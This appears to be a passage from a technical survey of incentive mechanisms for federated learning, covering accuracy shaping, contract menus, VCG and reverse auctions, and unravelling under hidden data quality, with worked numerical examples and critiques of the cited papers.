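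Dividing clients into more types lets the server match rewards to capabilities more closely, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it also reveals more about each client. The server learns much more about a hospital's resources when the hospital chooses from fifty contracts than when it chooses from two.

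## Paying clients with better or worse models instead of money

The menus in the previous section require the server to pay clients, and a federation of hospitals or carmakers may not have the money. The server can instead reward clients with the trained model, giving a more accurate version to those that contribute more. This is called accuracy shaping.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the classical theory of dividing rewards assumes they cannot be copied, while trained models are "infinitely replicable". A server splitting a pool of money must give one client less to give another more, whereas it can give every client the best model. However, no client can receive a model better than the one trained on everybody's data. Karimireddy and colleagues call a scheme feasible if it respects this limit.

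Once clients have gathered their data, giving any of them a less accurate model than possible is wasteful. The only reason to do it is to influence what data clients gather beforehand. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) gives the same reason for not always sharing all data.

### The rule for known costs

In the contribution game, only the client with the lowest cost gathers data, because the others get its model anyway. Karimireddy and colleagues prevent this by making the accuracy of client $i$'s model depend on its own contribution $m_i$. Let $m_i^*$ be the amount it would gather alone, $c_i$ its unit cost, and $\varepsilon$ a very small positive number. The client receives a model with accuracy

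$$\begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i+\varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

Up to $m_i^*$ examples, the client gets a model as accurate as one trained on its own data alone. It gathers that many without encouragement. Beyond $m_i^*$, an extra example would improve the client's own model by less than the example's cost $c_i$, so the server adds just enough of the other clients' data to make each further example worth slightly more than $c_i$. This continues until $m_i^{\max}$, where the promised accuracy reaches that of the jointly trained model. The server can't offer more than that, so the client stops gathering data.

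Take the earlier curve $a(m) = 1 - 2/\sqrt{m}$ and a unit cost of 0.001. As before, a client alone gathers 100 examples and gets a payoff of 0.70. If $n$ such clients join, each contributes the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$0.001\,m + \frac{2}{\sqrt{nm}} \le 0.3$$

| Number of clients | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples from each** | 100 | 200 | 261 | 288 | 299 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
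| **Payoff of each** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The contribution approaches 300 examples but never reaches it. A client training alone would have an accuracy of 0.80, and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the server can offer a gain of at most 0.2. That gain is enough to make contributing 200 more examples worthwhile.

No feasible scheme that satisfies individual rationality (IR) can collect more data than accuracy shaping. Each client must do at least as well as it would by training alone, and its model cannot be better than the joint one. Its data costs can therefore be at most the value of the joint model minus its payoff from training alone. Accuracy shaping brings every client to that limit.

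### Where the surplus goes

The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of this result. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that each client gets the same payoff as if it had trained alone. They say that the whole gain from working together goes into the accuracy of the model, and so to the people who eventually use it.

Clients might reasonably object to accuracy shaping because it can lower their joint payoff. Ten clients with a unit cost of 0.001 have a joint payoff of 7.0 under accuracy shaping. If the server simply gave everyone the joint model, they would gather only 100 examples between them, but their joint payoff would be 7.9. The best total for the group is 464 examples, and accuracy shaping makes them gather about 2,600. Karimireddy and colleagues say that collecting as much data as possible is arguably best for society in the long run. That may be true of self-driving cars, where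 better models protect people outside the federation, but it is harder to defend if only the clients benefit. The server can still impose accuracy shaping because clients in this model can only accept its terms or stay out.

Shaping also helps with problems that no client would tackle alone. Ten clients with a unit cost of 0.05 gather nothing in an ordinary federation, but under accuracy shaping they can gather about 169 examples and train a model with accuracy 0.85. Each client's share of the data costs it 0.85, so its payoff is still zero. In a second equilibrium nobody contributes, because a client has no reason to gather data if the others have none to share. At least for hard problems, this contradicts the paper's theorem that the equilibrium is unique. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could rule out the second equilibrium by committing to gather some data itself.

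When clients have different costs, the rule differs from client to client. A client with a cost of 0.001 per example must contribute 100 examples before it receives anything from the others, and then gains 0.001 in accuracy for each further example. With a cost of 0.002, the threshold is 63 examples and the gain is 0.002. In a federation of these two clients, they contribute about 188 and 133 examples, and both get a model with accuracy 0.89. Although the terms look worse for the client with the lower cost, its payoff is higher (0.70 against 0.62), so clients still benefit from finding cheaper ways to collect data. Karimireddy and colleagues call this property incentive compatibility, but it differs from incentive compatibility in contract theory because it assumes that clients cannot lie about their costs.

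### A punishment the server never carries out

In equilibrium, every client contributes $m_i^{\max}$ and receives the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give worse models to clients that contribute less. If one of ten clients stopped at 200 examples while the others gathered 261 each, it would get a model with an accuracy of 0.90 instead of the joint model's 0.96.

Karimireddy and colleagues call the threat credible, but they assume that the server follows its published rule. Once the client had stopped at 200, degrading its model would benefit nobody. A server that cared about the clients would be tempted to relent, and clients who expected this would go back to free-riding. The rule therefore works only if the server can commit to it, for example by contract or through software that it cannot override.

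The server also needs a way to produce a model of a chosen accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest training on part of the data or adding noise to the finished model. *Aequa* (Tastan et al., 2025) trains one network that still works, with somewhat lower accuracy, when parts of it are removed, and gives each client a wider or narrower version according to its contribution. It also extends the method to give clients models of different quality during training. Otherwise, because clients normally receive the current shared model in every round, a client could keep a nearly finished copy whatever the server gave it at the end. A client with the full model could also sell it to one with a degraded version.

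In the original scheme, clients send their actual examples to the server, which removes the main reason for federated learning. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) criticises this and proposes RealFM, in which clients send only model updates. The paper also objects to the assumption that a client's payoff rises linearly with accuracy, because an improvement from 98 to 99 percent is usually worth more than one from 48 to 49. Under one of its value functions, $1/(1-a)^2 - 1$, these improvements are worth 7,500 and about 0.15. In addition to the model, RealFM pays clients a share of the server's gain for every example beyond what they would gather alone, so they can end up better off than they would be by themselves.

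Bornstein and colleagues report that RealFM raised payoffs and contributions more than a thousandfold over their baselines. Much of this increase probably comes from the value function, which grows without limit as accuracy nears 100 percent. RealFM still needs each client's cost to set its threshold.

### When the server does not know a client's cost

Suppose the other clients supply 1,000 examples in total, and one more client has a cost per example of either 0.001 or 0.002. If the server knew the cost, it would get 243 examples from a low-cost client and 160 from a high-cost one, and would give either the full model. If the server doesn't know the cost, a low-cost client can claim a high cost and get the full model, with accuracy 0.941, for only 160 examples. Its payoff is then 0.78 instead of 0.70.

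In an appendix, Karimireddy and colleagues change the rule to deal with this. The client now faces one schedule, whatever its cost:

- Up to the 63 examples that a high-cost client would gather alone, it gets a model trained on its own data.
- From there to an amount $m_H$, each example earns slightly more than the high cost.
- From $m_H$ to a larger amount $m_L$, each example earns slightly more than the low cost.
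- At $m_L$ it gets the full model.

A high-cost client stops contributing at $m_H$ examples, because each further example would gain it about 0.001 and cost it 0.002. A low-cost client continues to $m_L$. The server chooses $m_H$ and $m_L$ to maximise the data it expects to receive.

It cannot raise both. If it asks for one more example from a high-cost client, it has to pay for it with 0.002 of accuracy, of which a low-cost client in the same position would keep 0.001. To keep the low-cost client from stopping there too, the server must let it have the full model for about one example less. With these costs, then, the server trades examples from the two types roughly one for one, and what it does depends on which type is more likely:

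| | Training alone | Cost known | Cost hidden, low cost more likely | Cost hidden, high cost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples from a low-cost client** | 100 | 243 | 243 | 160 |
| **Examples from a high-cost client** | 63 | 160 | 78 | 160 |
| **Accuracy for a low-cost client** | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Accuracy for a high-cost client** | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| **Payoff of a low-cost client** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
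| **Payoff of a high-cost client** | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If costs are hidden and the client probably has a low cost, the server gives up most of the data it could get from a high-cost client. It also hands out a degraded model as a regular part of the scheme. When costs are known, the degraded model is only a threat, and no client triggers it.

The switch between the last two columns comes when the two costs are about equally likely. Karimireddy and colleagues place it where the low cost has a probability of one third, because their derivation mistakenly divides by the high cost instead of the difference between the costs. The mistake matters when that probability is between one third and about one half. At 0.4, their amounts give the server 144 examples on average, while the single deal in the last column gives it 160.

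Their theorem on information rent says that a high-cost client gets the same payoff as it would alone, and a low-cost client may get more. Write $\hat m_L$ for the amount a low-cost client would contribute if its cost were known, $c_L$ for that cost and $\Delta$ for the other clients' total. The extra payoff is

$$\big[a(m_L + \Delta) - c_L m_L\big] - \big[a(\hat m_L + \Delta) - c_L \hat m_L\big]$$

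This formula comes from the proof. The version printed in the theorem compares $m_L$ with the wrong amount and gives zero in the last column of the table, where the rent is 0.08. The rent is zero whenever $m_L = \hat m_L$, as in the second-to-last column. As in the money example with unequal outside options, a low-cost client may earn no rent because it could train a better model alone.

The schedule depends on $\Delta$, which the appendix treats as a given number. But if costs are hidden, the other clients' contributions depend on costs that neither the server nor this client knows.

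### Rewards that depend on who turns up

In *Paid with Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) take up this difficulty with a server that knows the number of clients $N$ and the probability of each cost type, but not how many clients have each type. The server publishes a menu that lists a contribution $m_i$ and a model as the reward for each type. The joint model's accuracy depends on how many clients choose each option, so a client's reward is uncertain when it signs up. The server maximises the expected accuracy of the joint model.

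Wang and colleagues simplify the problem by noting that a client only cares about the expected value $t_i$ of the model it will receive, minus its cost $c_i m_i$. The server can therefore choose the best $t_i$ and $m_i$ first. After training, it gives each type a model worth a fixed fraction of the joint model's value, with the fraction set so that the expected value is $t_i$. No client then receives a model worth more than the joint model, whichever clients participate.

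Wang and colleagues calculate what a low-cost client expects by conditioning on there being at least one low-cost client, which is questionable. With two clients, each equally likely to have low or high costs, this makes the chance that both are low-cost one third. But a client learns nothing about the other's cost from knowing its own, so the chance should be one half. The difference matters less in larger groups.

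When the server knows every client's cost, the solution matches the result of Karimireddy and colleagues. Every client gets the best model, contributes more than it would alone, and ends up with the payoff it would have had alone. When costs are hidden, only the type with the lowest cost is sure to get the best model. The type with the highest cost still gets the payoff it would have had alone, and the types in between may get more. Clients with lower costs contribute at least as much as those with higher costs and get at least as good a model.

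*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) shows that a scheme that always gives somebody the maximum reward cannot also be strictly truthful, so it cannot guarantee that lying leaves a participant worse off. Wang and colleagues design menus that leave the lowest-cost client indifferent between its own option and the next one, and they assume that it then chooses honestly.

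### Two types of client

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, one unit of data costs a client either 0.02 or 0.01, and a perfect model is worth 100. Training alone, a high-cost client would use 715.6 units and get a model worth 69.6, while a low-cost client would use 1,148.5 units and get one worth 75.6. They computed the best menu for groups of 2 to 100 clients and for every mix of types. Under these menus, both types contributed more data and got better models than they would alone.

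As high-cost clients became more likely, the best menu tended towards a single deal for everybody, known as a pooling contract. The number of clients had much less effect, although larger groups led to a bigger gap between the two deals when there were two. The reason is again the trade between types. Their equations give these approximate amounts for ten clients:

| | High-cost client supplies | Low-cost client supplies | High-cost client's model is worth | Low-cost client's payoff |
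|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 high-cost, 2 low-cost, costs known** | 1,930 | 2,980 | 93.9 | 64.2 |
| **80% chance of high cost, costs hidden** | 1,920 | 1,920 | 93.6 | 74.4 |
| **2 high-cost, 8 low-cost, costs known** | 1,970 | 3,050 | 94.7 | 64.2 |
| **20% chance of high cost, costs hidden** | 890 | 3,030 | 73.1 | 64.2 |

Low-cost clients earn a rent of about 10 when all clients get the same deal. If most clients are low-cost, the rent disappears, and the few high-cost clients get a much worse model.

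Wang and colleagues measure the information cost as the value the joint model loses when the server doesn't know the clients' costs. They find that it is largest when there are few clients and the two types are about equally likely. If one type is much more likely, the server can design the menu for that type and lose little on the other. With equal odds, the equations give a loss of about 1.6 for two clients (84.3 instead of 86.0, allowing for rounding) and about 0.7 for ten. These losses are small because more data barely improves accuracy at that point. With ten clients, the server gets over a fifth less data, but the model loses less than 1 percent of its value.

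### What their Theorem 1 proves

As with money menus, the server need only compare neighbouring types. Theorem 1 expresses this by stating that two sets of conditions are equivalent:

- (a) no type prefers another type's option to its own;
- (b) contributions never fall as costs fall, and each type is exactly indifferent between its own option and that of the next more expensive type.

As printed, (a) uses type $j$'s cost $c_j$ for a type-$i$ client that takes type $j$'s option, although the client would still have its own cost $c_i$. This would force all types to have the same payoff. The condition in the original problem and the proof both correctly use $c_i$.

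Even with the correction, condition (a) implies (b) only for the best menu, though (b) always implies (a). Suppose the server offers each type the data amount and model it would have if it trained alone. The high-cost option is then 715.6 units for a model worth 69.6, and the low-cost option is 1,148.5 units for one worth 75.6. A low-cost client gets 64.2 from its own option and 62.4 from the other, and a high-cost client also prefers its own. So (a) holds, but (b) fails because the low-cost client is not indifferent. The proof shows that the best menu has no such slack, because the server could use it to get more data from the high-cost type. The server can therefore use (b) to find the best menu, but should not use it to check whether another menu is honest.

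### More types, and clients with very high costs

Wang and colleagues tried three sets of costs with ten clients and five equally likely types. When all types would train alone, the lowest-cost type contributed less in the federation than it would have alone, because it would have taken the next type's option if the server had asked for more. When no type would train alone, all five contributed and received fairly accurate models.

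In the third set, the highest unit cost was 0.5, 500 times the lowest. The client type with that cost contributed 104.3 units and got a model worth 52.2, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that small players gain from the collaboration. The client does get a model it would not otherwise have had, but 104.3 units at 0.5 each cost 52.15, so its payoff is the same as if it had stayed out, as their own break-even result requires.

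A server that pays with money may exclude high-cost clients to save on rents, but Wang and colleagues prove that a server that pays with models never excludes anyone. It can always offer an excluded type a model as good as that type would train alone, in return for the data that type would gather alone. The server loses nothing, no other type would prefer this deal to its own, and the pool of data grows. The proof assumes that all clients would get the same accuracy from the same amount of data, which is unlikely if one hospital has a research department and another doesn't.

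They also claim that without a contract, hidden costs mean that either nobody contributes or no equilibrium exists. This seems too pessimistic. Their definition requires each contribution to be best both for one client acting alone and for all clients of its type acting together, and these conditions conflict. Under the ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, two clients with the curve $1 - 2/\sqrt{m}$ and equally likely costs of 0.001 and 0.002 each contribute about 61 examples if their cost is low and 25 if it is high. Their expected total is 86 examples, compared with 91 when costs are known. Hidden costs make free-riding only slightly worse in this example, so accuracy shaping has to overcome much the same problem whether or not costs are known.

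## Auctions that ask clients to report their costs

In an auction, the server asks clients for their costs directly instead of inferring them from the clients' choices in a contract menu. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's overview lists the reverse auction as the most common type in federated learning. The server announces that it needs model updates, each client bids a price, and the server buys from the cheapest. In a forward auction, buyers outbid each other, so several servers would have to compete for the same clients.

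### Paying the lowest losing bid

In an invented example, training an update costs three clients 2, 3 and 5 respectively, and the server needs two updates. If the server knows these costs, it pays the first two clients 2 and 3, for a total of 5.

Now suppose that each client knows only its own cost, and that the server pays each winner its bid. A client that bids its true cost earns no profit, so every client bids above its cost. The client with cost 2 could bid 4.9 and still win, and it would bid roughly that if it knew its rivals' costs.

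The server can remove this temptation by paying both winners the lowest losing bid, which is 5. A client's bid then affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it does. The client with cost 2 is paid 5 whether it bids 2 or 4.9, and if it bids more than 5, it misses out on a profit of 3. The client with cost 5 could win by bidding 2.5, but the lowest losing bid would then be 3, so it would lose 2. Bidding the true cost is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others bid.

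The server now pays 10 instead of 5. The difference is information rent, of which 3 goes to the client with cost 2 and 2 to the client with cost 3. More competition lowers the payment, and a fourth client with a cost of 3.5 would cut it to 7. But if costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the server pays on average exactly twice the winners' costs, however many clients bid.

The same payments follow from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. It pays each client the amount by which its presence lowers the other clients' total cost. Without the client with cost 2, the server would use the other two, at a cost of 8. With it, the other clients' cost is 3, so the client gets $8 - 3 = 5$. For the client with cost 3, the calculation is $7 - 2 = 5$. The losing client gets nothing because its presence doesn't lower the others'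 cost.

Under this rule, a client's profit is the total cost of doing the work without that client, minus the true total cost of doing it with them. The client's bid can't change the first amount, so the client wants the second to be as low as possible. The server tries to minimise the same total, and an honest bid helps it do so. This argument depends on payments in money, so it fails when a server can reward clients only with models.

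### Honest bids, efficient choices and the budget

Requiring both honest bids and efficient outcomes limits how the server can reduce payments. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if honesty is a dominant strategy and the outcome is always efficient, the payments must belong to a class that Groves had proposed. In this class, each client gets its VCG payment plus an amount that may depend on the other clients' reports but not on its own. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to smoothly connected restricted sets of preferences and gave an example where it fails without this condition.

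The costs between 0 and 6 form a set of this kind. If the server subtracted any amount from the VCG payments in the example, a client with a cost of 6 would lose money by bidding. The server must therefore pay at least 10 to get honest bids, select the cheapest clients and ensure that no client loses money.

The payments also rarely balance. Green and Laffont (1979) credit Hurwicz, Walker and their own earlier work with proving, in various settings, that no such mechanism can always make payments and charges cancel out. They suggest treating the planner as an extra participant that absorbs the surplus or shortfall. A server with its own money can play this role, and it then needs only weak budget balance, meaning it pays out no more than the model brings in.

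Even weak budget balance can fail. Suppose a model trained by two of the three clients is worth 8, and a model trained by one is worth nothing. Training costs 5 in total, so it is worth doing, but the VCG payments are still 5 to each of the two clients, so the server pays 10 for a model worth 8.

Requiring honesty to be the best strategy only on average, given a common prior, doesn't always solve the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one buyer and one seller of a single object, whose private valuations are independent. It proves that when either of them might value the object more, in general no mechanism can make honesty best on average, leave both willing to take part, and produce every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* attributes the result to the rents that both sides must receive for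 honesty. For example, if a server privately values an update at 6 and a client's private cost is 4, the VCG rule pays the client 6 and charges the server 4, so an outsider has to supply 2. Federated auctions usually avoid this case by assuming that the server's valuation is public.

### What a prior is worth

Suppose that costs in the example are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, that everybody knows this, and that each update is worth 8 to the server. If the server pays winners their own bids, then in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium a client bids the average of its highest rival's cost, given that this is above its own cost $c$:

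$$b(c) = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{36 + 6c + c^2}{6 + c}$$

The three clients bid 4.33, 4.67 and 5.52, so the server pays the two lowest bidders 9 in total. In this example, that is less than it would pay in an auction where each winner receives the lowest losing bid, but averaged over all possible client costs, the server pays 9 in both auctions. Economists call this revenue equivalence.

To do better, the server has to use the prior itself. As in the design of Xu and colleagues, it treats each client's cost as higher than it is. With costs evenly spread from zero, this again means doubling the cost, so any cost above 4 counts as more than 8. The server therefore refuses bids above 4 and pays winners the lowest losing bid or 4, whichever is less.

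| | Paid for costs of 2, 3 and 5 | Server's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs known** | 5 | 11.50 |
| **Winners get their own bids** | 9 | 7.00 |
| **Winners get the lowest losing bid** | 10 | 7.00 |
| **Lowest losing bid, with a ceiling of 4** | 8 | 7.41 |

The ceiling raises the average gain by 6 percent, but it leaves the server with fewer than two updates 26 percent of the time. If the prior is wrong, the ceiling can eliminate the server's gain. With costs of 5, 6 and 7, for example, the server would buy nothing, but without the ceiling it would pay 14 for updates worth 16.

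Clients still have a dominant strategy under the ceiling, so only the server relies on the prior. If the server pays each winner its own bid, the clients rely on the prior too. For example, a client with a cost of 3 that believes costs go up to 10 would bid about 7.1 and lose to a client with a cost of 5 that bids 5.52.

### A VCG auction for federated learning

Cong, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products*, adapted VCG to clients that have two secrets, their costs and how much data they hold. The auction has four steps:

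1. Each client submits a sealed bid stating its cost and the most it can supply.
2. The server chooses the amounts that maximise the value of the model minus the reported costs.
3. The clients deliver, and any client that cannot supply what it promised pays a heavy penalty.
4. The server pays the clients.

Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020, revised in 2024), in *A VCG-based fair incentive mechanism for federated learning*, set the payment to client $i$ at

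$$p_i = r(x^*) - r(z_i^*) - \sum_{k \ne i}\left[c_k(x_k^*) - c_k(z_{ik}^*)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the value of the model, $c_k$ is client $k$'s cost, $x^*$ is the best set of amounts, and $z_i^*$ is the best set without client $i$. Client $i$ is paid the value it adds plus the costs its presence saves the other clients.

In the earlier example, two clients hold one unit of data each, with costs of 1 and 2, and a model trained on $S$ units is worth $8\sqrt S$ to the server. In a VCG auction, the server buys both units, worth 11.31. If either client were absent, it would have one unit, worth 8, so it pays each client 3.31 and keeps 4.69. When it offered each client 2, it kept 7.31, but it had to know that neither cost was above 2. The VCG auction is more expensive here because the server can run it without that knowledge.

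Neither client gains by lying about how much data it has. If the client with cost 1 claimed to have only half a unit, its profit would fall from 2.31 to 1.30. If it claimed two units, the server would ask for both and the client would incur the penalty.

Cong and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy in the auction, and that the auction is efficient, individually rational and weakly budget balanced. Weak budget balance requires a client's data to add less value as others contribute more. This is plausible when examples are interchangeable, but it fails for the model worth 8 only if two clients train it. The original procurement paper also assumed that the clients' data is worth at least as much together as separately, which is compatible with diminishing returns only if the values add up. The 2024 revision drops this assumption.

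The server's revenue comes from the model's users, whose valuations are also private. Cong and colleagues assume that the server charges users the model's full value through a scheme due to Crémer and McLean. This scheme requires users' valuations to be correlated in a known way, so the design as a whole depends on a prior, even though the clients' side doesn't.

Clients can't easily report an entire cost curve, so in the 2024 revision they report the cost of one more unit at each amount the server tries, and the server interpolates the rest of the curve. In a simulation with ten suppliers and 10 percent noise, the amounts settled near the optimum after 50 rounds of reports. Honesty remains the best strategy only if the interpolated cost curves lie below the true ones everywhere except at the chosen amounts. Cong and colleagues argue only that this is likely, because noisy regressions tend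 to underestimate slopes.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Cong and colleagues added a second payment to even out the price per unit of data, and trained a neural network to set it. In one simulated case, ten clients all had a high cost of 0.8, and payments totaled about 6.64, more than the revenue of 6.24. Only 3.13 of this was VCG payments, and the rest was the added payment of about 0.35 to every client, including the six whose data the server rejected. Cong and colleagues put the probability of such cases below 1 percent. The added payment also gives clients a reason to sign up with data the server doesn't want.

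### A buyers' market

*Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that bargaining power shifts to the server as suitable clients become plentiful. Client $i$ has an efficiency $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, and improves the model's accuracy by $q_i$ at a cost of $q_i^2/(1+\delta\theta_i)$. The server values this improvement at $\lambda q_i$.

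If the server knows $\theta_i$, it asks for $\lambda(1+\delta\theta_i)/2$ and pays exactly the cost. If it knows only that efficiencies are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it adds the information rent to the cost, as with the contract menus. For $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, it then asks for $(1+2\theta_i)^2/6$. The formulas give these results:

| Client's efficiency | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
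| **Output, efficiency known** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| **Output, efficiency hidden** | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| **Client's profit, efficiency hidden** | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| **Server's gain, efficiency known** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Server's gain, efficiency hidden** | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

As with the earlier menus, only the best type's output stays the same. (The paper prints the inequality between the two outputs backwards, although its formulas and explanation are right.) The server's average gain over all efficiencies falls by 28 percent, from 0.50 to 0.36.

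The loss was far smaller in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With 10 to 35 clients training image models, the server's payoff was at most 1.7 percent lower when efficiency was hidden, and often less than 0.5 percent lower. They take this as evidence that paying information rent nearly closes the gap. In their model, however, an average gap of half a percent would require $\delta$ to be about 0.01, which means the most and least efficient clients would differ in cost by only 1 percent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much payoff the server loses to hidden information when clients' costs differ substantially.

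Despite the title, this mechanism is a contract menu with a continuous range of types, followed by a selection of the clients with the best reputations. Clients do not compete on price, because the server values each client's output independently of what the others produce and adds up these values, so no client's contract depends on another's report.

### How auction designs stand now

*Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, a survey by Tang, Yu and colleagues, points out that work on reverse auctions usually assumes a single server, whereas in practice several may want the same clients. A client can then refuse a low price and sell elsewhere, so a server that caps its price may get less data than it planned for. Some designs, such as FedBidder, allow for competing servers. In FedBidder, each server calculates its bids from its budget, its chance of winning and the data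 that clients offer. But according to the survey, these designs tend to assume that clients arrive one after another before the auction, when in reality some arrive during training.

Some newer auctions buy privacy, as Xu and colleagues' design does. In differential privacy, a number $\epsilon$ limits how much a client's noisy updates can reveal about any one record, and a larger $\epsilon$ means less noise. In *Privacy as Commodity* (2026), the cost to client $i$ is $v_i\epsilon_i$, where $v_i$ is the client's cost per unit of privacy loss. The mechanism must make truthful reporting of $v_i$ a dominant strategy and also get clients to report $\epsilon_i$ truthfully.

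If an auction ensures truthful reporting of $v_i$ but nothing else, clients can easily exploit it. Suppose the server pays 3 per unit of $\epsilon$ and a client has $v_i = 2$. If the client sells one unit honestly, it earns $3 - 2 = 1$. If it claims to sell two units but adds enough noise to give up only one, it earns $6 - 2 = 4$. To catch this, the server needs some way to check the noise as well as a good payment rule.

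### Bids that reveal costs

When an auction makes it best for clients to bid their true costs, their bids reveal those costs. If a hospital bids 3, the server and anyone who intercepts the bid learn that its cost is 3. Payments also reveal information, since two winners that are each paid the losing bid of 5 learn that the loser's cost is 5.

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Federated Learning with Privacy-Preserving Incentives for Aerial Computing Networks*, have clients randomise their bids before sending them to the server, in this case a drone that recruits devices on the ground. A client with cost $c$ sends the bid $c'$ with probability proportional to

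$$\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\sqrt{\frac{|c-c'|}{\Delta}}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible costs. Bids close to the true cost are more likely, and a smaller $\epsilon$ hides the cost better. The server knows the overall distribution of costs, so it can estimate the average cost behind each bid. It ranks clients by their past quality per unit of estimated cost. So this approach, unlike a plain auction that pays the lowest losing bid, needs a prior.

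Suppose a client's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 5. At $\epsilon = 1.1$, the default in the simulations, a client sends its true cost 63 percent of the time. The server therefore estimates that a client bidding 2 has a cost of 3.1. If a client with a cost of 5 sends that bid and the price is 4, the client loses 1. The proof of individual rationality does not cover this case, because it uses the server's estimate in place of the client's true cost.

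The auction is also only approximately truthful. Wang and colleagues prove that a client can gain at most $\epsilon\Delta$ by lying, and that a client's profit never exceeds $\Delta$. At $\epsilon = 1.1$, the limit on the gain from lying is larger than the highest possible profit, so it guarantees nothing. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gain is at most a tenth of $\Delta$, but any bid is then at most 11 percent more likely under one cost than under another, so the server learns almost nothing about costs.

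In the simulation, 20 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits over 20 rounds. Accuracy was about the same with randomised bids as with true ones. This may only mean that costs had little effect on which clients the server chose, since it also learned each client's quality during training.

### Contributions with several dimensions

The lowest bid isn't always the best offer. Suppose a server needs one update, which is worth 8 if the client's data is well labelled and 5 if it is badly labelled. One client has good labels and a cost of 4, and another has bad labels and a cost of 3. If the server pays the chosen client's cost, it gains 4 from the first client but only 2 from the second.

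The server can instead score each offer by its value minus the bid and buy the one with the highest score. It pays the winner the price at which its score would equal the runner-up's, here $8 - 2 = 6$. This is the VCG payment again, so bidding the true cost remains a dominant strategy. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes several auctions that consider factors besides price. FMore, which Zeng also helped design, selects the clients with the highest scores. Jiao's design considers the amount of data, how far its mix of classes differs from the overall mix, and the wireless channel the client requests.

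With many clients and a budget, finding the best group can take too long, so servers often use quick approximate methods. VCG payments then no longer guarantee honesty, because a client might do better with a false bid that steers the server towards a better group. Honest bidding is still in each client's interest if a client never loses its place by lowering its bid, and if each winner is paid the highest bid with which it would still have won. According to Tang and colleagues, FAIR is based on this kind of payment and also estimates the quality of each client's training. In simulations with 20 to 80 percent of the data mislabelled, FAIR produced more accurate models than a simple greedy selection.

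All these payment rules require the server to judge quality for itself. If the client with bad labels in the example claims that its labels are good, its score rises to 5 and it wins. The server pays it 4 for an update worth 5, and gains 1 instead of the 2 it would have gained from the better client.

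## Hidden data quality and the departure of the best clients

When clients are rewarded with the shared model instead of money, a client that passes off bad data as good makes the reward worse for everyone. Clients with good data have the most reason to leave because they could train a decent model alone, and each one that leaves makes the shared model worse for the rest.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described this kind of decline in the used-car trade, where a lemon is a bad car. In his example, the quality $x$ of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $1.5x$, so both would gain from a sale at a price in between. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they judge them by the average. At a price $p$, owners offer only cars of quality up to $p$, whose average quality is $p/2$. These cars are worth $0.75p$ on average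 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. If buyers and owners had the same information, even if both knew only the average, they would trade. Economists call this collapse unravelling. Akerlof used the same argument to explain why Americans over 65 had difficulty buying medical insurance. As the price rises, the healthier customers drop out.

The market would not collapse if quality ran from 1 to 2 instead. Every owner would sell at a price of 2, and the average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer. Hidden quality does the most damage when the differences in quality are large compared with the gains from trade.

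### Clients that want the same model

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) ask in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* whether a group of clients training a model together can unravel too. In their setting, all clients want a model that does well on the same target, such as diagnosing a disease in the general population, but none can sample from that target directly. A client's type $\theta$ is the largest possible gap between a model's error on the client's data and its error on the target. It is zero for perfect data and may be high because of poor sensors or bad experimental conditions.

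A client that trains alone on $n$ examples can be confident that its error exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$2\left[\alpha(1+n)^{-\gamma} + \beta + \theta\right]$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the learning problem. For a group, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\theta$ is the average of the members' types, weighted by how much data each supplies. A client's payoff falls by $a$ for each unit of this error bound and by $c$ for each example it gathers. Clients judge models by the bound because they don't know the true error. Because the bound averages the distances, two clients whose data err in opposite directions get no credit for cancelling each other out.

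More data reduces the first term but not the damage from $\theta$. Clients with good data and clients with bad data therefore gather the same number of examples if they train alone.

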